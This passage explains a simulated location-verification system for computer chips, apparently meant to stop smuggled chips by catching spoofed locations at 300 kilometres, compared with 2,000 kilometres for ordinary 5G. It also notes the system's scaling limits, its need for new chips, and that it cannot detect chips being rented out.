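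In simulations, the location-checking system caught every attempt to pass off a chip 300 kilometres away as local. Ordinary 5G caught every attempt only when the chip was 2,000 kilometres away. Each simulation had one chip per base station, but a real station might have to check thousands. The design also needs new chips with the radio built in. The system could make smuggled chips useless, which no check on a provider can do, but like other location checks, it would not detect when a chip is rented out.
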